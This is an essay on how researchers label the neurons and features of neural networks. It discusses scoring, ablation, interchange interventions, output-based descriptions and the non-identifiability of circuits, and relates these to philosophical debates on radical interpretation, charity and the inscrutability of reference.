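With a good agent and enough runs, a researcher can usually separate a word from its meaning, or a cue from the thing it accompanies, by writing a text that contains one without the other. Labels that are too broad are fairly easy to catch. Labels that are too narrow are more likely to go unnoticed, especially when a neuron responds to any of several unrelated things and the label names only one. The best defence is to run the model on a large, varied collection of texts and examine every strong activation the label doesn't cover. Even then, researchers can miss exceptions that nobody has thought of. The explainer and the agent that tests its labels may also miss the same exceptions, since both were trained on much the same human writing.

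No text can separate labels that apply to exactly the same things, such as "the years 2000 to 2003" and the label about Clinton and Bush. We also can't use activations on texts to choose between the two accounts of the period neuron, because they differ only about what the network does next.

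## Intervening on the network, and the readings that remain

A neuron's activation on a text depends only on earlier parts of the network. Its effects depend on its outgoing weights and on what later layers compute. An engineer could change or remove those effects by changing the outgoing weights, without altering the neuron's activation on any text. Two explanations can therefore agree about what activates a neuron on every possible text and still conflict about what its activation does.

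Intervening on OpenAI's period neuron could help test whether it prepares for a capital letter or helps count sentences. If setting its activation to zero after a period makes capitalised words less likely, that supports the first account. The same intervention might also disrupt a count of sentences, in which case each account would describe part of what the neuron does.

### Ablation scoring

Ablation scoring, the costlier test that Bills and colleagues also tried, is an intervention. It measures how much the network's output changes when the simulator's predictions replace the neuron's real activations. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

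1 − E[JSD(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] / E[JSD(m(x, n = μ), m(x))]

Here m(x) is the network's normal output on the text x, which gives the probabilities for the next token at each position. The neuron n takes the predicted activations s(x) in the numerator and stays at its average activation μ in the denominator. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. E is the average over texts.

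Suppose holding the neuron at its average activation shifts the network's output by 0.04, while using the predicted activations shifts it by only 0.01. The score is then 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75. A score of 1 means replacing the real activations with the predictions leaves the output unchanged, and 0 means the predictions are no better than the average.

Unlike correlation, this score depends on how much each error affects the output. A missed activation lowers it a lot if the network's next word depends on that activation, and hardly at all otherwise. If a neuron has no effect on the output, both averages are zero and the score is undefined. OpenAI still mostly used correlation, which seemed a reasonable proxy.

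Ablation scoring still gives the same score to explanations that lead to the same predicted activations, as correlation does, so it can't distinguish the two accounts of the period neuron. To distinguish them, a test has to use the explanation to predict the network's output.

### Swapping activations between sentences

Huang and colleagues tested the effect claim with what they call an interchange intervention. They ran the network on a base input b, but replaced the neuron's activation with z, the activation it has on a source input s. In their example, b is "The year after 2023 is" and s is "The year after 2000 is".

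If M(s) is the network's run on s, M_{a←z}(b) is its run on b with the neuron a set to z, and τ picks out the answer, the effect claim is that for every pair of inputs:

τ(M_{a←z}(b)) = τ(M(s))

In the example, both sides should be 2001. The percentage of pairs for which the equation holds is the interchange intervention accuracy. One attraction of the method is that z is a value the neuron really takes on some input. Setting a neuron to an arbitrary high value may put the network into a state that no text would produce. (An interchange can also do this, since the swapped value may never occur alongside the other neurons' values, but the risk seems smaller.)

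The researchers applied the test to labels about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense after "yesterday", and naming a country's capital. Since a network may spread a concept over many neurons, they swapped groups of neurons as well as single ones. They ranked the neurons in three ways: by explanation score for labels about the concept, by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the concept's words in the test inputs, and at random. They then swapped the top 1% of each ranking, the top 6%, and so on until they had swapped all the neurons.

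On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation score had about the same effect as randomly chosen ones. Labels about numbers did better than chance, but far worse than the ranking by activations. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the network's answer in the expected way. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect, but 20% of a layer in GPT-2 XL is 1,280 neurons.

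This counts against the labels more than against activations as evidence. The ranking by activations had an advantage because it used words from the test itself, but its success still suggests that the activations contained information about which neurons mattered, and that the labels and their scores lost most of it.

The effect claim is also very demanding for a single neuron. If fifty neurons each carry a share of the information about the year, swapping any one of them may leave the answer at 2024, although all fifty contribute to it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron could always pass on some other task, so failing one task weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it.

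### Descriptions drawn from effects

If explanations written from activating texts reveal little about a unit's effects, an explainer could start from the effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a unit that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model produced more words about war. They needed both facts to conclude that the unit promotes the concept of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

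They tried two ways of describing a unit by its output. VocabProj takes the unit's direction v and applies the matrix W that the model normally uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token:

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before this step. The tokens with the highest and lowest scores in w are those the unit would most promote or suppress if it acted directly on the output. TokenChange, the only intervention of the two methods, instead holds the unit at a high activation on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both cases, a language model then writes a description from the list of tokens.

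The researchers tested every description in two ways. In the input test, a model wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that did not, and the description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. In the output test, a judge read three sets of generated texts, one written with the unit amplified and two with other units amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the description. A judge guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

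Descriptions written from activating texts usually did better on the input test, and those written from effects did better on the output test. For one group of features in Gemma-2, a small Google model, the judge matched 49% of descriptions written from activating texts, 57% from VocabProj and 55% from TokenChange. Descriptions that combined the sources did best overall.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described different aspects that fitted together, as with the war unit, and in another 23% the output description was more general. In the remaining 13%, they had no clear relation. If both descriptions of such a feature are accurate, what the unit responds to and what it does need separate labels, and it is a mistake to treat them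 as competing explanations.

Descriptions of a feature's effects can also help researchers find new texts that activate it. Some of Gemma-2's features are called dead because they never activated on a large reference collection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts from the output descriptions of such features, or from the tokens on their lists, and activated 62% of the features in one part of the model and 9% in another. A researcher who worries that a label is too narrow could search the same way for texts the label misses.

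However, the output test is noisy and poor at distinguishing between similar descriptions. A description passes if it fits the unit's own texts better than those from two randomly chosen units, so "war" and "armed conflict" would probably both pass. The methods also work best for effects that a list of words can express. VocabProj might well reveal a period neuron that promotes capitalised words, but a neuron that adds one to a count of sentences may not favour any particular words.

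Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, used steering to correct a common error in labels for image models, which is naming the animal in an image when the unit responds to the background. They gave a model a blank white image, added one unit's direction to its activations, and prompted it to describe the image. For one unit, the top-activating images led to the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", but the steered model described a cluster of thin branches with dark berries. Among the 300 units on which the two methods' scores differed most, an explainer given whole images with the active regions highlighted gave animal labels to 125 units that responded to the background. Steering made this mistake for none. On most measures steering alone still produced worse labels than the images did, and combining the two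 worked best.

### Counting the readings of a small network

Causal evidence can separate some explanations that fit the activations equally well. It is harder to tell whether only one explanation remains, because nobody can list every possible reading of a large network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They asked whether the standard tests make an explanation identifiable, meaning that no other explanation passes them.

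The main example is a network trained to compute XOR, which takes two inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Several algorithms can compute this. One checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. They give the same answers through different intermediate steps, so they imply different labels for the neurons between input and output.

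An imaginary network with two hidden neurons shows how to test such labels. Its inputs are x and y, its neurons are h₁ = x + y and h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂.

| x | y | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

h₁ means "at least one input is 1" with a cut-off of 0.5 and "both inputs are 1" with a cut-off of 1.5, and its activations fit both labels. But h₂ can only mean "both". If h₁ also meant "both", the two neurons would both be false in each of the first two rows, and no rule could produce an output of 0 in one row and 1 in the other from these values. So h₁ must mean "at least one", and the network computes "at least one, but not both".

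Méloux and colleagues applied a check of this kind to a trained network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they then listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the network's computation. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

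They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. This count excludes trivial variants that swap the names of 0 and 1, and the researchers consider most of the remaining readings incompatible with one another.

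Large numbers like these arise easily because the choices multiply. If each of six neurons has three possible cut-offs and the choices are independent, there are 3⁶ = 729 readings. Networks may also compute the same result in two ways. Suppose the imaginary network had two more neurons, max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x), added their values to its output, and counted any output above 0.5 as 1. Either pair of neurons could then compute XOR without the other. Researchers who kept different pairs would find different algorithms. Each would be right about the neurons they kept, but neither algorithm would be the whole explanation, since the network runs both and adds the results. Some of the conflicts among the 85 circuits may be harmless in this way, though redundancy can't account for hundreds of readings of a single circuit.

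#### Larger networks and more tasks

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of readings found by starting from a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings found by starting from an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. The search left out the largest circuits, so the true numbers are higher.

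Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. The researchers trained networks to compute between one and six logic gates at once with the same hidden neurons. The number of readings fell significantly up to four tasks, then showed no clear change. The fall makes sense if a network trained on more tasks has less room for redundancy, and if a label for a shared neuron has to fit every task that uses the neuron.

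A language model is vastly larger than these networks but also does vastly more, so it is hard to know which trend matters more there. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but argue that someone would have to show this. The only larger network they tested distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. In its last few layers alone, they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. This is evidence about how many circuits there are, but it doesn't settle how many readings the whole network has.

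The XOR result is unusual in this debate because the researchers had nearly all the relevant facts, including every weight and the network's behavior on every combination of inputs. If their tests captured everything that makes a reading correct, the choice among the readings that passed would be indeterminate, much as Quine claimed for translation. Lewis would have replied that the tests lacked some constraint, and here his reply seems reasonable. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter test could require an explanation to account for every state of the network and to give causal evidence for leaving any component out. Such a test would reject both partial explanations of the imaginary four-neuron network. The researchers doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough.

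Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond by asking which differences between explanations matter. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test for this, they alter parts of a network that play no role in the task and compare the internal activations of the resulting variants. They built networks by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 once. Four designs sorted the list and two counted. The average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting designs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting designs. This approach could group many of the 45,543 readings together, as Davidson grouped the two temperature scales, but it wouldn't choose between groups that differ.

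### When almost any algorithm fits

So far, the units have been neurons or directions chosen in advance. Many researchers instead train a map to find the best place to intervene. The map turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. The researcher swaps some of those numbers between two inputs, then applies the map in reverse to turn the result back into activations. If the swaps change the output as a proposed algorithm predicts, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm.

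Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this conclusion is empty if the map can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, some map will make any algorithm for a task fit any network perfectly:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
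- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. Since each input has its own list of activations, the map can use the list to identify the input. After a swap, it can select whatever activations will make the network give the algorithm's answer. The map then works as an enormous lookup table, so we learn little about the network from the match.

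The researchers also trained such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm checked the order of the names. Flexible maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained language models, whose weights were random. They also aligned it, though less well, with small trained models that had failed to learn the task.

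However, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation to new inputs should play a crucial role in these tests. They also suggest restricting the map to linear functions when there is good reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. In the largest model they studied, accuracy with a linear map rose roughly as the model learned the task. One would expect a sound test to behave this way, though the researchers say they cannot formally justify that intuition.

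The theorem strengthens an older argument. Putnam and John Searle held that on a lenient account of computation, almost any physical system implements almost any program, since one can always pair the system's states with the program's. Philosophers hoped to avoid this by requiring the pairing to respect causes and hypothetical changes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* adds that whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which translations of its states we allow. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even a perfect match under intervention does not establish where in the network each step of the algorithm is represented.

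#### A linear map can also mislead

A later paper with the same lead author shows that linear maps are not entirely safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model in which one direction, g, records whether a sentence's subject is male or female, and another, v, makes the next verb plural. In English the first has nothing to do with the second. Suppose that g and v are at right angles and have length 1, and that a researcher's map combines them into one direction:

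u = (g + v) / √2

Take two sentences that differ only in that one has "man", at −1 along g, and the other has "woman", at +1. Their activations differ by 2g. Swapping the amount along u from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence therefore changes the activations by:

(u · 2g) u = √2 u = g + v

The swap has moved the activations one step along v, although the two sentences did not differ along v. If that step is large enough, the network writes "are" instead of "is", and it appears to use gender to choose the verb form. The researchers call this kind of false discovery a parasite feature. They trained maps that found this one in a real language model.

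They found a more worrying example in arithmetic. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4 and carries the one. A slightly flexible linear map found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to do the carrying, since changing it could turn 91 into 81. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions the map had used, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The feature could control the answer, but the model hardly needed it to add. (Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence rather than proof.)

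These results suggest checking whether removing the unit makes the network worse at the task, and whether the direction that distinguishes the inputs is also the one that changes the output. The two directions could line up in genuine subject-verb agreement, but they were at right angles in the parasite cases.

A neuron that someone picks in advance is less exposed to these problems because no trained map is involved. Sparse-autoencoder features are less clearly protected. An autoencoder isn't trained to match a particular algorithm, but Sutter and colleagues speculate that it could still merge two unrelated directions into one feature. A label based on the feature's activating texts and a label based on its effects would then both be accurate, but it would be wrong to infer that the network normally uses what the first label describes to produce the effects described by the second.

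### Permuting what words refer to

In all these cases, a strange reading survives because something else changes to make up for it. Philosophers have studied the same manoeuvre in language. Quine's proxy functions were one version. If I(n) is the thing that a name n stands for, I(P) is the set of things that a predicate P is true of, and π is the one-to-one pairing of objects with their partners, the new interpretation is:

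I′(n) = π(I(n)) and I′(P) = {π(x) : x ∈ I(P)}

A thing's partner is in the new set exactly when the thing was in the old one, so "n is P" keeps its truth value. The same method works for relations and for words like "all" and "some".

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that, as things actually are, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees. His definitions preserve the sentence's truth value in every possible circumstance, including those in which there are no cherries on trees. He concluded that fixing the truth conditions of whole sentences does not fix what their words refer to.

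In *The Inscrutability of Reference* (1979), Davidson supposes that everything has exactly one shadow. We can then take a person's name to refer to that person's shadow, and "is tall" to be true of the shadows of tall things. He accepted that no evidence would favour one scheme over the other, but didn't find this alarming, because an interpreter needs the truth conditions of sentences, and both schemes get those right.

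One objection is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that this only adds sentences to the theory, and that one can reinterpret "cause" along with the rest. Lewis answered in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that this misunderstands the proposal, which requires words to actually stand in the causal relation to what they refer to, whatever anyone says about it. His answer is especially plausible for a neural network, because when a researcher changes an activation, whether the output changes doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the word "cause".

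#### Evans's reply, tried on a network

Gareth Evans answered Quine in *Identity and Predication* (1975) by looking at how expressions combine. He thought an interpreter should match whole sentences and also explain how speakers understand new combinations of familiar words. In a simplified version of his argument, a native speaker has a word for "white" and combines it with "gavagai". If "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, he should accept the combination for a brown rabbit with one white foot, because the foot is a white rabbit part. If he accepts it only for rabbits that are white overall, that is evidence against translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part".

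A defender of the translation "rabbit part" could retranslate "white" as "part of a white rabbit", but the native also uses the word for huts and clouds, which are not parts of rabbits. The defender might then try "part of a white whole", and Hookway and Richard would insist that some adjustment will always work. Evans's argument at least makes each adjustment harder, because the new translation has to work in every combination in which the word occurs.

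A neuron's downstream connections can likewise help rule out readings. In the imaginary XOR network, the label "both" fitted the activations of h₁ perfectly but failed because of how the output combined h₁ with h₂. The number of readings also fell as Méloux and colleagues added tasks, as Evans would lead us to expect. A neuron that contributes to four tasks is like a word that occurs with rabbits, huts and clouds, since a label that is odd but workable for one use may fail for another. A researcher has an advantage over the linguist because she can list all of a neuron's outgoing connections, while nobody can list all the combinations in which a speaker might use a word.

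Testing how each neuron's value combines with others doesn't rule out every rival reading. The tens of thousands of readings of the XOR network had already passed such a test. How many readings remain depends on how many ways the network uses each neuron and how freely an interpreter may choose cut-offs and maps. If a researcher fixes the cut-offs or the type of map beforehand and then tests the labels on new inputs, there are fewer ways to adjust one part of a reading to compensate for a change in another.

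Evans's argument is also much weaker against a true permutation than against rabbit parts. A rabbit has many parts, which is why "white" was a problem, but each thing in Davidson's example has only one shadow. If we reinterpret "white" and "rabbit" with the same pairing, "white rabbit" applies to the shadows of white rabbits, and every other combination works the same way.

The same is true for units in a network. Suppose units labeled "rabbits" and "white things" both feed a third labeled "white rabbits". Someone could say instead that the three units stand for rabbits' shadows, the shadows of white things, and the shadows of white rabbits. No swap or ablation would count against this, because the new labels predict the same activations and effects as the old ones. To reject the new labels, we would need a theory of content that ties the first unit to rabbits themselves, or some reason to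 prefer the plainer labels.

Rival interpretations of this kind disagree only about what a unit stands for. Suppose a researcher claims that the word "rabbit" activates a unit and that the unit makes the word "burrow" more likely. Both claims are about strings of text and probabilities, so reinterpreting what the unit stands for doesn't change them. A sceptic could also permute what the researcher's own words refer to, but the same could be done to physics, so this gives us no special reason to doubt her findings about the unit.

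## Checking the assumptions of charity

No text or intervention favors the label "rabbits" over "rabbits' shadows", yet nobody would choose the second. The likelihood ratio is 1, so anyone who chooses between them is relying on a prior belief. People who explain neurons share several such beliefs but seldom state them. These beliefs play the same role as charity in interpreting people, and the philosophical dispute about charity is a good guide to where they need support.

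### Charity and humanity

Quine took the term "charity" from Neil Wilson, who suggested in 1959 that we should interpret a name as referring to whatever makes most of the speaker's statements about it true. Quine used charity mainly to catch bad translations. If a translation has speakers agreeing that it is raining and not raining, the translator has probably misunderstood their word for "and" or "not", because a mistake in translation is more likely than such a silly belief.

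Davidson gave charity a much larger role. His interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together. If the speaker could believe anything at all, then when he says "Es regnet" in the rain, he might mean that it is snowing, because he always mistakes rain for snow. Davidson has the interpreter assume that the speaker is mostly right about his surroundings, as she sees them, and work out the meanings from there.

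An interpreter can still find a speaker wrong in particular cases. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson imagines a companion who sees a ketch sail past and calls it a "yawl", which is another kind of two-masted boat. The companion may have misjudged the boat, but if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he more likely uses the word differently.

Davidson held that charity "is forced on us" if we want to understand anyone. An interpreter needs somewhere to start, and he also argued that a mistake has to be about something, which requires a background of true beliefs. If a man seemed to think that rabbits were not alive, had no fur and were not animals, we would have little reason to say that his beliefs were about rabbits. On this view, a creature that seemed wrong about nearly everything would have no beliefs for us to interpret.

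Critics have attacked both arguments. Colin McGinn pointed out in 1977 that the interpreter can solve for meaning by holding beliefs fixed in any known way, even by assuming they are false. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that real linguists already know a lot about other languages and human psychology, so they never face Davidson's problem in its pure form. And even if the interpreter can't start without assuming that the speaker is mostly right, it doesn't follow that he is.

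Richard Grandy thought it was a mistake to interpret people so that their beliefs come out true, as the principle of charity recommends. In *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), he describes Paul, who arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in plain view with a martini glass is drinking water and is not a philosopher. The only man who really has a martini is out of sight in the garden, and he is a philosopher. If we want Paul's beliefs to be true, we should say that he is talking about the man in the garden, which is absurd. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, we instead look for a pattern of beliefs, desires and surroundings as much like our own as possible. We then interpret Paul as having a false belief about the man he can see, which is the mistake we would have made.

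Lewis set out six constraints on interpreting Karl in *Radical Interpretation*:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he should, given his history, with allowance for understandable errors. (This is close to Grandy's humanity.)
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he takes part in a convention of speaking truthfully in his language.
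- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules assigns truth conditions to his sentences.
- Manifestation: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- The triangle principle: his beliefs and desires come out the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Five of the six assumptions apply only to someone who believes, wants or speaks. The sixth, generativity, concerns only the form of the interpretation and is the easiest to apply to neurons.

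### Five assumptions about units

The usual way of explaining a neuron relies on at least five assumptions. Each has a rough counterpart in interpreting people.

| Assumption | Where the method relies on it | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The unit has one meaning | asking the explainer for a single label | a word means the same from one use to the next |
| Strong activations show the meaning | showing the explainer the top excerpts | what a speaker says in clear view of a rabbit counts most |
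| Weak activations are noise | setting a cut-off, or rounding small values to zero | some remarks are slips of the tongue |
| A shorter description is likelier | choosing between labels that tie | generativity |
| The unit serves the network's task | reading the label as a claim about effects or content | rationalization |

Grandy's principle of humanity may be a better model here than charity. A charitable explainer would choose the label that made the fewest activations count as errors, and a label with a long list of exceptions could leave no errors at all. An explainer following Grandy would still call something a rabbit neuron if it misfired on "habit", provided the network could plausibly fail to distinguish the two words. But Grandy could rely on our knowing what mistakes people make, because we are people. Nobody has comparable knowledge of which errors are natural for a neuron.

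### What training selects

Davidson's defence of charity concerns a person's beliefs as a whole. He argues that most of them have to be true, though any one can be wildly false. A neuron has no beliefs, so his defence gives no reason to expect a neuron to be orderly. The best replacement appeals to training, which adjusted the network's weights to improve its predictions. A neuron that is still active afterwards is presumably there because it helps, much as a heart is there because it pumps blood.

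This argument has a fairly exact form for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight toward zero. Let L be the average prediction error on the training texts and λ the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to minimise:

L + (λ/2) Σw²

When training has fully settled, no small change to any weight w lowers this total, which means that:

∂L/∂w = −λw

If w is above zero, the right-hand side is negative, so raising w slightly would reduce the prediction error, and only the penalty prevents it. The penalty would have shrunk a weight to zero if it made no difference to the predictions. Each remaining weight therefore improves the predictions, at least at the margin.

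Training of large models usually stops well before it converges, so the equation holds only approximately. Even if it held exactly, it would support only the last of the five assumptions. L is an average over all the training texts, and a neuron can lower it by helping a little with rabbits, dates and copyright notices. If a network must track more things than it has neurons, sharing neurons this way may be the most useful arrangement, so selection for usefulness can produce neurons with several meanings.

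The argument also does not establish that a label describes the useful part of what a neuron does. An accurate description of when a neuron activates could describe a by-product, like the thumping sound of a heart, which played no part in the heart's evolution.

The argument is weaker still for sparse-autoencoder features. Researchers train the autoencoder after they have trained the network, and nothing in that process selects a feature for its contribution to the network's predictions. A feature can inherit a purpose if it matches something the network's training produced, but the explanation was supposed to help us find out whether it does.

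### Explanatory Optimism

A bolder way to support the assumptions is to say that networks like these must be intelligible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of an intelligence, provided that the intelligence contains implicit knowledge of how things work and belongs to a suitable class. In its weak form, this holds for most such behaviour. They leave the definition of the class to later work and acknowledge that they offer no argument that the principle is true, but they claim that interpretability research can't succeed without it.

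The research's need for Explanatory Optimism is a reason to hope the principle is true and to test it, but it isn't evidence for it. Davidson's similar claim that charity is forced on us had more support, because he could say that a creature we can't interpret charitably has no beliefs, so the interpreter misses nothing. But if Explanatory Optimism is false of some network, the network will still predict text just as well, and there will be facts about how it does so that people cannot grasp.

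Even if the principle is true, it gives little support to the usual method. Under the strong form, people can take as much time as they need and use good explanations, memory devices and other tools. A network could be intelligible in that sense even if none of its neurons had an accurate five-word label.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi do argue for a related claim. Philosophers of science have long defended the no-miracles argument, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network's accurate predictions about data it has never seen would likewise be a miracle if its internal states did not correspond, at least approximately, to things in the world.

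In reply to the original argument, Bas van Fraassen said that successful theories are no miracle because scientists discard the unsuccessful ones. Training likewise discards weights that predict badly. This explains why a network does well on texts like those it trained on, but it explains less about why it does well on texts unlike them, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi emphasise generalisation. They accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

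Their argument seems reasonable for a network as a whole, but it doesn't show which unit corresponds to which thing, or that single units correspond to anything. Similarly, a physicist's theory can be approximately true even if no single symbol in its equations stands for an object.

### One meaning or several

Researchers turned to autoencoders mainly because many neurons seemed to have several meanings, and low explanation scores also suggest that they do. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports tests of 100 random neurons in each of several small language models. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from each neuron's top texts, then used the label to distinguish ten texts that activated the neuron from ten that didn't. In an ordinary model, it was right only 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

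A wider ordinary model reached 66.7%, while a model of the same width that lets only the strongest activations through reached 86.6%, so the improvement came from sparsity and not from the extra neurons. How easy neurons are to label therefore depends a good deal on how engineers build the network, and the assumption that each neuron has one meaning may not be safe for every model.

Some recent work suggests that ordinary neurons are much easier to interpret. Nick Cammarata, who also worked on OpenAI's 2023 study, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable as they are. He estimated that about nine in ten neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if we treat each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that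 a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

These findings conflict less with the older ones than they seem to. If a neuron does one thing when its value is positive and another when it is negative, a single label will score badly and the neuron will seem incoherent, even though two labels would have been enough. A neuron with a "main" function can also have lesser ones. A neuron that never contributes two concepts at the same time could still contribute the concept of rabbits in one text and of dates in another. The results are good news for anyone who explains neurons, but they support one label for each sign of a neuron's value, with exceptions, more than one label for each neuron.

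#### When theory predicts one meaning

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, proved that under certain conditions training should produce neurons with exactly one meaning. They suppose that a set of hidden variables generates each input, as the amounts of fur, wheels and so on might generate a picture, and that a network learns to classify the inputs. Suppose further that:

- there are exactly as many neurons as hidden variables;
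- the variables are never negative and are usually small, with occasional large values;
- activations are never negative either;
- the activations' variance within each class is fixed;
- among the networks that classify best, training finds the one with the lowest energy, meaning the smallest average squared activation.

Each neuron then equals one hidden variable multiplied by a positive constant.

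A simplified case shows why. Take two independent variables, z₁ and z₂, that each have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and a neuron with activation h = az₁ + bz₂. Its variance is a² + b², which we hold at 1. Its energy is the variance plus the square of the mean:

E[h²] = 1 + (a + b)²

If the neuron responds to z₁ alone, then a = 1 and b = 0, and the energy is 2. If it mixes both variables equally, then a = b ≈ 0.71, and the energy is 3. Mixing takes more energy only because negative activations are banned. Without the ban, a could be 0.71 and b could be −0.71, which would give an energy of only 1, the lowest of the three. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, neurons aligned with single variables when both the variables and the activations were non-negative, and stayed mixed when the network could use negative activations.

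So selection can favour single meanings, which the general argument from training could not establish. But the proof applies only when a network has as many neurons as variables, and according to the superposition hypothesis, language models have too few. Zhou and Klindt also proved that when a network has fewer neurons than its task has relevant dimensions, the best solution generally distorts the variables, so that the activations are not even a weighted mixture of them.

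Another of their theorems is more encouraging for autoencoders. If only a few variables are active at once, and the right answer depends on a suitable smaller set of mixtures of them, then the activations contain enough information to recover every variable. An actual autoencoder may still fail to recover them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test of four standard designs on artificial activations with 100 values each, built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, each design accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them found only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth found 43%. When every feature was equally common, the fourth design found 99.9% of them and the other three found almost none.

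### Strong and weak activations

It is reasonable to start with a neuron's strongest activations. A neuron affects later layers through its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights, so an activation of 6 contributes sixty times as much as one of 0.1. But weak activations can be so common that they contribute more in total. If a neuron has an activation of 6 on one token in every thousand and 0.1 on the other 999, the weak activations add up to nearly 100, compared with 6 for the strong one.

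Labels written from a unit's strongest activations describe its weaker ones less well. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports that scores fell significantly when the researchers tested labels on random excerpts alone instead of a mixture of top-activating and random ones. The autoencoder's features still scored higher than the units they were compared with, especially in early layers. The researchers add that the random test is probably harsh on features that activate rarely.

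Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption about weak activations, that a feature's activation is not usually both small and important, the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. They point out that some popular autoencoder designs commit researchers to it. One design keeps only a fixed number of the largest values for each token, and another sets everything below a threshold to zero. Anyone who scores a label on the resulting activations can't tell whether the discarded values mattered.

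With an ordinary neuron, a researcher can easily check whether the weak activations are noise by setting every activation below the proposed cut-off to zero, leaving the others alone, and seeing whether the network's predictions get worse. If they do, the weak activations were not noise, and a label that ignores them does not fully describe the neuron's effects.

### Choosing the shorter label

When two labels tie, most people take the shorter one. A common way to make this exact is to halve a label's prior probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. If E₁ takes ℓ₁ bits and E₂ takes ℓ₂, then:

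P(E₁) / P(E₂) = 2^(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)

Suppose the exception in "rabbits and hares, except in rhyming recipes" takes 20 extra bits to state. The plain label then starts out about a million times as likely. This matches most people's confidence that they can ignore the exception. It also explains why they would take a real exception seriously once someone found it, since a few clear failures of the plain label could outweigh 20 bits.

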